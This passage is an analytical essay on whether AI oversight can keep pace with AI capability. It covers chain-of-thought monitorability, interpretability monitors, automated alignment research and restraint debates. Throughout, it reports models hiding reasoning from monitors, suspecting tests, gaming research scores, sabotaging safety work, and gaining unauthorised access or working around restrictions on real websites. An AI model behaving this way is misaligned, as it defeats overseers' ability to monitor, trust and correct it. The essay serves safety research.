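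OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. It examines two abilities that could make this monitoring harder: solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after the first stage of training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes to their architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text from other models could increase control over the written reasoning. The paper calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, which is fair, because a model that could leave something out doesn't necessarily do so.

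An earlier study by OpenAI was more encouraging. It found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning. Larger models were somewhat better at it, but more training after the first stage and more time to think made models worse at it. AISI has since found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving things out when researchers tell them to. They still have difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words, and the tests don't show how often models do it without being told to.

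In simulations where monitors saw only the models' actions, recent models also evaded detection more often than earlier models did. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

Many of these changes were foreseeable. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.) drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how the oversight of AI was likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) had found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

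The slopes from the four games don't capture the problem these findings reveal, because a stronger opponent in the games doesn't give the overseer less evidence than a weaker one would. When a model stops writing down its reasoning, even a monitor that improves as fast as the model has less evidence to judge. Touchette and Lloyd's bound applies here, since better judgement can't replace information that never reaches the controller. Comparing how fast the monitor and the model improve is then the wrong test, and developers would have to find another source of information.

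In 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, considered whether it was being evaluated, according to ifeng. If models behave differently when they suspect a test, developers can't assume that a monitor will succeed as often in use as it did in testing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

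### Monitors that look inside the model

The other source of information is the model's *activations*, the numbers that pass through its network while it works. They are present whether or not the model writes anything. Researchers in *interpretability* try to work out what these numbers mean.

Anthropic's interpretability team originally aimed to understand a network completely by taking it apart into components and describing how they work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team has moved away from this aim over the past year, towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, so overseers who read only text may miss more.

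Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Lindsey reports better progress with tools that translate activations into ordinary language. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in its production systems, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had made a similar change by late 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes their move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems, with experiments to test whether the work helps.

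A controller doesn't need a complete model of the system it controls. A monitor whose only job is to decide whether to stop an agent needs to detect just the few kinds of thought that precede serious harm. This makes the task smaller, but the monitor still has to detect those thoughts in a form that nobody has seen before.

A tool's translation of a model's activations is hard to check, because the model never wrote those thoughts down. A person can read the same written reasoning as a monitor, but when the monitor relies on activations, the tool may be the only evidence of what the model was thinking. Researchers can test such a tool by training a model to have a secret aim of their choosing and checking whether the tool reveals it. Passing this test shows that the tool can find planted aims, which may look different inside the network from aims that a model acquired by accident.

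## Whether control can grow along with what it controls

AI models now help build and run monitors for other models. Progress that makes models harder to oversee may therefore also improve their overseers. If so, it is misleading to give the controller and the controlled system separate growth rates, such as 20% and 50% a year, and ask when one overtakes the other.

### Two feedback loops

Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes two loops that could run at the same time. In the capabilities loop, AI systems help developers build more capable AI systems, which then help to build even more capable ones. In the safety loop, people use the AI systems they can already use safely to improve what he calls *security factors*, and this lets them safely use more capable systems. He lists three of these factors:

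- *Safety progress* is the ability to develop more capable AI safely. AI could do alignment research, or find and fix the software flaws that a rogue AI would exploit.
- *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development is. AI could design and run tests, or make the forecasts.
- *Capability restraint* is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. AI could help competitors negotiate agreements and check that everyone keeps them.

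The safety loop can keep people in control by outpacing the capabilities loop or by restraining it. Carlsmith notes that heavy restraint also stalls the safety loop, because it then has no better AI to work with.

In the earlier model, required control grows as the power *a* of the system's capability. If AI does most of the work on control, available control might also grow as some power *b* of that capability. Suppose *a* is 1 and capability grows tenfold. Required control then grows tenfold, while available control grows 6.3-fold if *b* is 0.8 and 15.8-fold if *b* is 1.2. Control keeps up in the long run if *b* is at least as large as *a*. The speed of AI progress doesn't affect this, because both quantities depend only on capability.

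Nobody has measured *b*. Carlsmith worries most about a value near zero, where AI speeds up work on capabilities while people still have to do the safety work themselves. He thinks this probably leads to disaster unless the alignment problem turns out to be fairly easy or people show a great deal of restraint.

### What AI has contributed so far

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI agents could discover a hidden aim that researchers had trained into a model. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and a system that combined the findings of many agents succeeded 42% of the time.

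In April 2026 the company reported an experiment in which AI also did the research, on weak-to-strong training, a problem Burns and colleagues had studied in 2023. Two human researchers spent a week on it and recovered 23% of the gap between teacher and student. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, then recovered 97% in a total of 800 hours. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

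The agents' best method worked well on new mathematics problems and about half as well on coding. When Anthropic tried the method on a larger model with its production training system, it made no statistically significant difference. Some agents also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, and ignored the weak teacher.

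AI has also made it possible to check far more material than people could read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests they had been told were simulations, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. To look for more cases, the company searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the search flagged. At one minute each, reviewing those would take a person about 77 years of full-time work.

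The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is good news, but four cases are a small test of the searcher. A searcher with a 50% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about one time in sixteen. With 95% confidence, finding all four rules out only detection rates below about 47%. An earlier AI search covered about 141,000 transcripts but did not include a set that also had internet access, which contained the transcript with the fourth incident.

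Anthropic has since added a faster control. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a classifier looks for attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because AI blocks the action, the person doesn't have to react within seconds.

### Safety work is harder to grade

The weak-to-strong experiment suited AI agents because each attempt got a score. Capability research often has such scores too, since researchers can check whether a new training method improves a benchmark result. Much safety research has no comparable score. If an AI writes an argument that a future model won't deceive its users, nobody can run that model to check, and an expert may not be able to tell whether the argument is sound or merely persuasive.

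Carlsmith calls this problem *evaluation failure* and treats it as one of three fundamental objections to his proposal. Another is *differential sabotage*, in which an AI that wants power does good work on capabilities and deliberately poor work on safety. Poor evaluation makes such sabotage easier. The third is that any AI capable enough to help substantially might also be capable enough to take over, so people would have to solve much of the alignment problem before they could use it.

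Carlsmith's follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, separates experimental work from conceptual work, which is harder to check. He is more hopeful about automating the experiments, and thinks their results could help people learn to evaluate the conceptual work. This is plausible for questions such as whether a monitor catches planted faults, but less convincing for questions about systems that don't exist yet, because the experiments have to use weaker systems.

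Controllers built from the same models as the systems they control share their faults. A thousand copies of one reviewer may catch hardly more errors than a single copy. Goel and colleagues found that different models' mistakes are becoming more alike, which makes using a mix of models less helpful. Adding AI labour can therefore increase the amount of checking much faster than the chance of finding an error.

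Developers also need time to establish that a model can be trusted. Suppose they let a model do safety work only after a year of checks. If capability grows by 50% a year, the model will by then have two thirds of the newest model's capability. If capability quadruples every year, it will have a quarter. The delay does little harm while progress is steady but much more if the capabilities loop accelerates, which is when the model's help would be most valuable.

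Some researchers conclude that people must make radical progress on alignment before AI can contribute to it safely. Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish to give up such a powerful source of labour on present evidence, especially without seriously trying to use it. He is right that the objections don't show that such work must fail. But an attempt can do harm if developers use its apparent success to justify building the next model.

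### Does the controller start with an advantage?

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are more optimistic, putting the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They argue that developers have powers over an AI system that no parent, employer or government has over people. Developers can read and change any number inside the system. They can choose everything it learns from, run large numbers of experiments, and reset its memory after each one so that it can't adapt to them.

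They also rely on *gradient descent*, the method that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training to improve its performance. If a model used part of its network for a secret plan to kill people, they expect training to dismantle that part and reuse it for something that improves the model's score. Finally, they argue that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, and that this could continue indefinitely.

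Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, agrees that developers can see and change the numbers inside a model, but points out that they don't necessarily understand those numbers. When an aircraft tends to pitch to the left in thin air, its designers can usually find out why fairly quickly, but finding a satisfying explanation for why a language model answered "apple" instead of "banana" might take decades. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* adds that research into how models work may eventually show people how to align models, but might first show them how to make models more capable.

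Byrnes also thinks that the most powerful future systems may work differently from today's language models. A system that keeps learning while it is in use, as people do, changes whenever it learns something new, so the developer's experiments describe a version that no longer exists. He also doubts that training would always remove a hidden plan, because a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain's learning erasing it. Belrose has replied that their argument applies to any system whose training method acts directly on its internals, not just to language models.

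These advantages add to control's growth rate only if they increase as AI improves. Access to a model's internals is a large advantage, but developers have had it from the beginning and can't gain it again. In the growth model, it is a head start, which only delays the point at which control falls short. Developers' understanding of the internals could keep improving, so the pace of interpretability research matters more than the access itself.

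Resets may even become less useful, since repeating a test a million times adds little if the model recognises the test. The claim that each generation can control the next also needs more support, because a long chain of oversight is likely to fail somewhere unless the later steps get easier.

### When attack and defence both improve

In some contests, equal progress on both sides eventually favours the defender. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined what happens as attackers and defenders both invest more. They found cases in which the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later, a pattern they call *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

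Searching software for security flaws is one of their examples, and simple arithmetic shows the pattern. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance p of finding any one of them, independently of each other. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in by finding at least one that the defender missed, which has a probability of

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

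| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

The attacker does best when both sides search moderately well. If both search badly, the attacker seldom finds anything, and if both search well, the defender has already repaired almost everything. Measuring only while p rises from 1% to 10% would therefore suggest that better AI is disastrous for defenders, while measuring from 90% to 99% would suggest the opposite. As models improve, the slopes that Engels and colleagues measured in their oversight games might change in the same way.

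The defender's eventual advantage depends on the number of flaws staying the same. If AI also writes ten times as much code, and the program has 100 flaws instead of 10, the attacker's chance at p = 99% rises from 9% to 63%. To bring it back to 9%, each side's chance of missing a given flaw would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. Defenders also need time to install repairs, and some equipment never gets them.

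In software security, unlike in oversight, it can help if both sides use the same model, because a defender who runs it first will find most of the flaws that an attacker would find later. But this works only where people can list the weaknesses and remove them. Nobody can fix an overseer's tendency to trust a well-written explanation the way a programmer fixes a line of code.

### An AI with a control problem of its own

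The capabilities loop might also slow down because the AI systems in it try to avoid losing control. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018), an economics paper, examines this possibility using Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such an AI might take over the world because almost everything is useful for making more paperclips.

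In Gans's model, every person or AI has a certain strength, and the stronger can take everything the weaker own. The paperclip AI starts with a strength of zero. It could build another AI that specialises in gaining power, but it would then face the problem that people face with AI. The new AI would be stronger, have a different goal, and want more resources than the paperclip AI could protect. It would take the paperclip AI's resources, and paperclip production would stop. Gans proves that the paperclip AI will therefore not switch the new AI on. It may still build an AI that specialises in research, which can't seize anything and has the same reason not to build a power-seeking AI.

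Gans's result assumes that an AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. He accepts that the result fails if an AI can become more powerful while keeping its original goal. It might also fail if an AI is better than people at specifying what its successor should want. Gans doubts this, arguing that a successor unsure whether its work was finished would keep gathering power instead of switching itself off.

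The proof also treats the loss of control as certain. Suppose the paperclip AI can make 1,000 paperclips with what it has and a million with the world's resources. If it has more than a one in a thousand chance of controlling its successor, building the successor produces more paperclips on average. An AI that expects people to replace it soon has even less to lose. People face the same control problem and are building more capable AI anyway, which is a further reason for doubt. At most, the model shows that an AI may have a reason for caution, which disappears once the AI has solved the control problem for itself.

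### Slowing the controlled system

People can also satisfy the inequality by slowing the system down. Whether this helps depends on how much control improves with time and how much only with AI capability. Suppose human research improves available control by 10% a year by itself, and AI's help multiplies this with an exponent *b* of 0.8. If *a* is 1, a year of progress has these effects:

| Growth in AI capability | Growth in required control | Growth in available control |
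|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 52% |
| 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 300% | 300% | 233% |

With these invented numbers, control keeps up as long as capability grows by less than about 61% a year. Slower growth gives human contributions, including research, laws and institutions, more time to accumulate for each step in capability.

Carlsmith suggests that the best time to slow down may be when AI systems can greatly improve the security factors but can't yet overpower humanity, given the precautions in place. He calls this the *sweet spot*. If it covers a tenfold range of capability, developers pass through it in 3.3 years if capability doubles every year, or in ten months if it doubles every three months. Carlsmith accepts that the sweet spot may not exist, or that people may fail to get useful work out of these systems. He also understands why people distrust a plan to race towards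 danger and slow down at the last moment.

AI companies are now debating restraint of this kind. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), an Axios report of 24 November based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, describes internal models far more powerful than the public ones. The sources say that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some employees want to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others want to stop training new ones. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

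A developer can also restrict what a model can reach without making it less capable. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. For example, it had submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considered the harm minimal, but turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed its security and monitoring measures.

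Suspending live internet access in evaluations immediately reduces the control required, because a model without access can't submit a form to a government website. But tests without the live internet resemble real use less closely, and a model may recognise them as tests more easily. The suspension also covers only evaluations, while the report also concerns Claude's everyday work inside the company. And a restriction works only if people apply it correctly. In the four earlier incidents, a supposedly offline test was connected to the internet.

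### The case against holding back

Competition is the most common objection. A developer that is three months ahead can pause for three months before a rival has the most capable model. If that rival is less careful, the pause may have made the world less safe. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that humanity's survival depends on every developer staying within what it can handle, so one company's margin is not enough. Byrnes expects that somebody would eventually build a dangerous system out of ambition, carelessness or curiosity, even if controlling AI were technically easy.

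This is a stronger argument against pausing alone than against pausing together. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, a German news article, recalls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for a joint slowdown, which left open how anyone would measure the pace. To measure it, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Pachocki published some of OpenAI's figures, even though they help its competitors.

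A shared measure would make an agreement easier to check, but it would cover only part of what matters. Perplexity describes a model after the first stage of training. Much of the recent improvement has come from a later stage, reinforcement learning, which Mills's sources also blame for models that cheat to get higher scores. A company could therefore keep to a limit on perplexity and still make its models much more capable. Perplexity also doesn't measure how much control the company has over them.

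Holding back has other drawbacks. Patients wait longer for medicines that AI could help discover, and defenders wait longer for tools that find flaws in their software. If only a few companies can use the best models, those companies gain a lot of power over everyone else, and fewer outsiders can look for faults in the models.

Anthropic's objection is more basic. It told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, supports this, since unreleased models carried it out, according to Mills. An unreleased model may also be doing research for its successor, so keeping it from the public doesn't stop the capabilities loop. To slow that loop, a company would have to limit the model's work on AI research or stop training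 new models.
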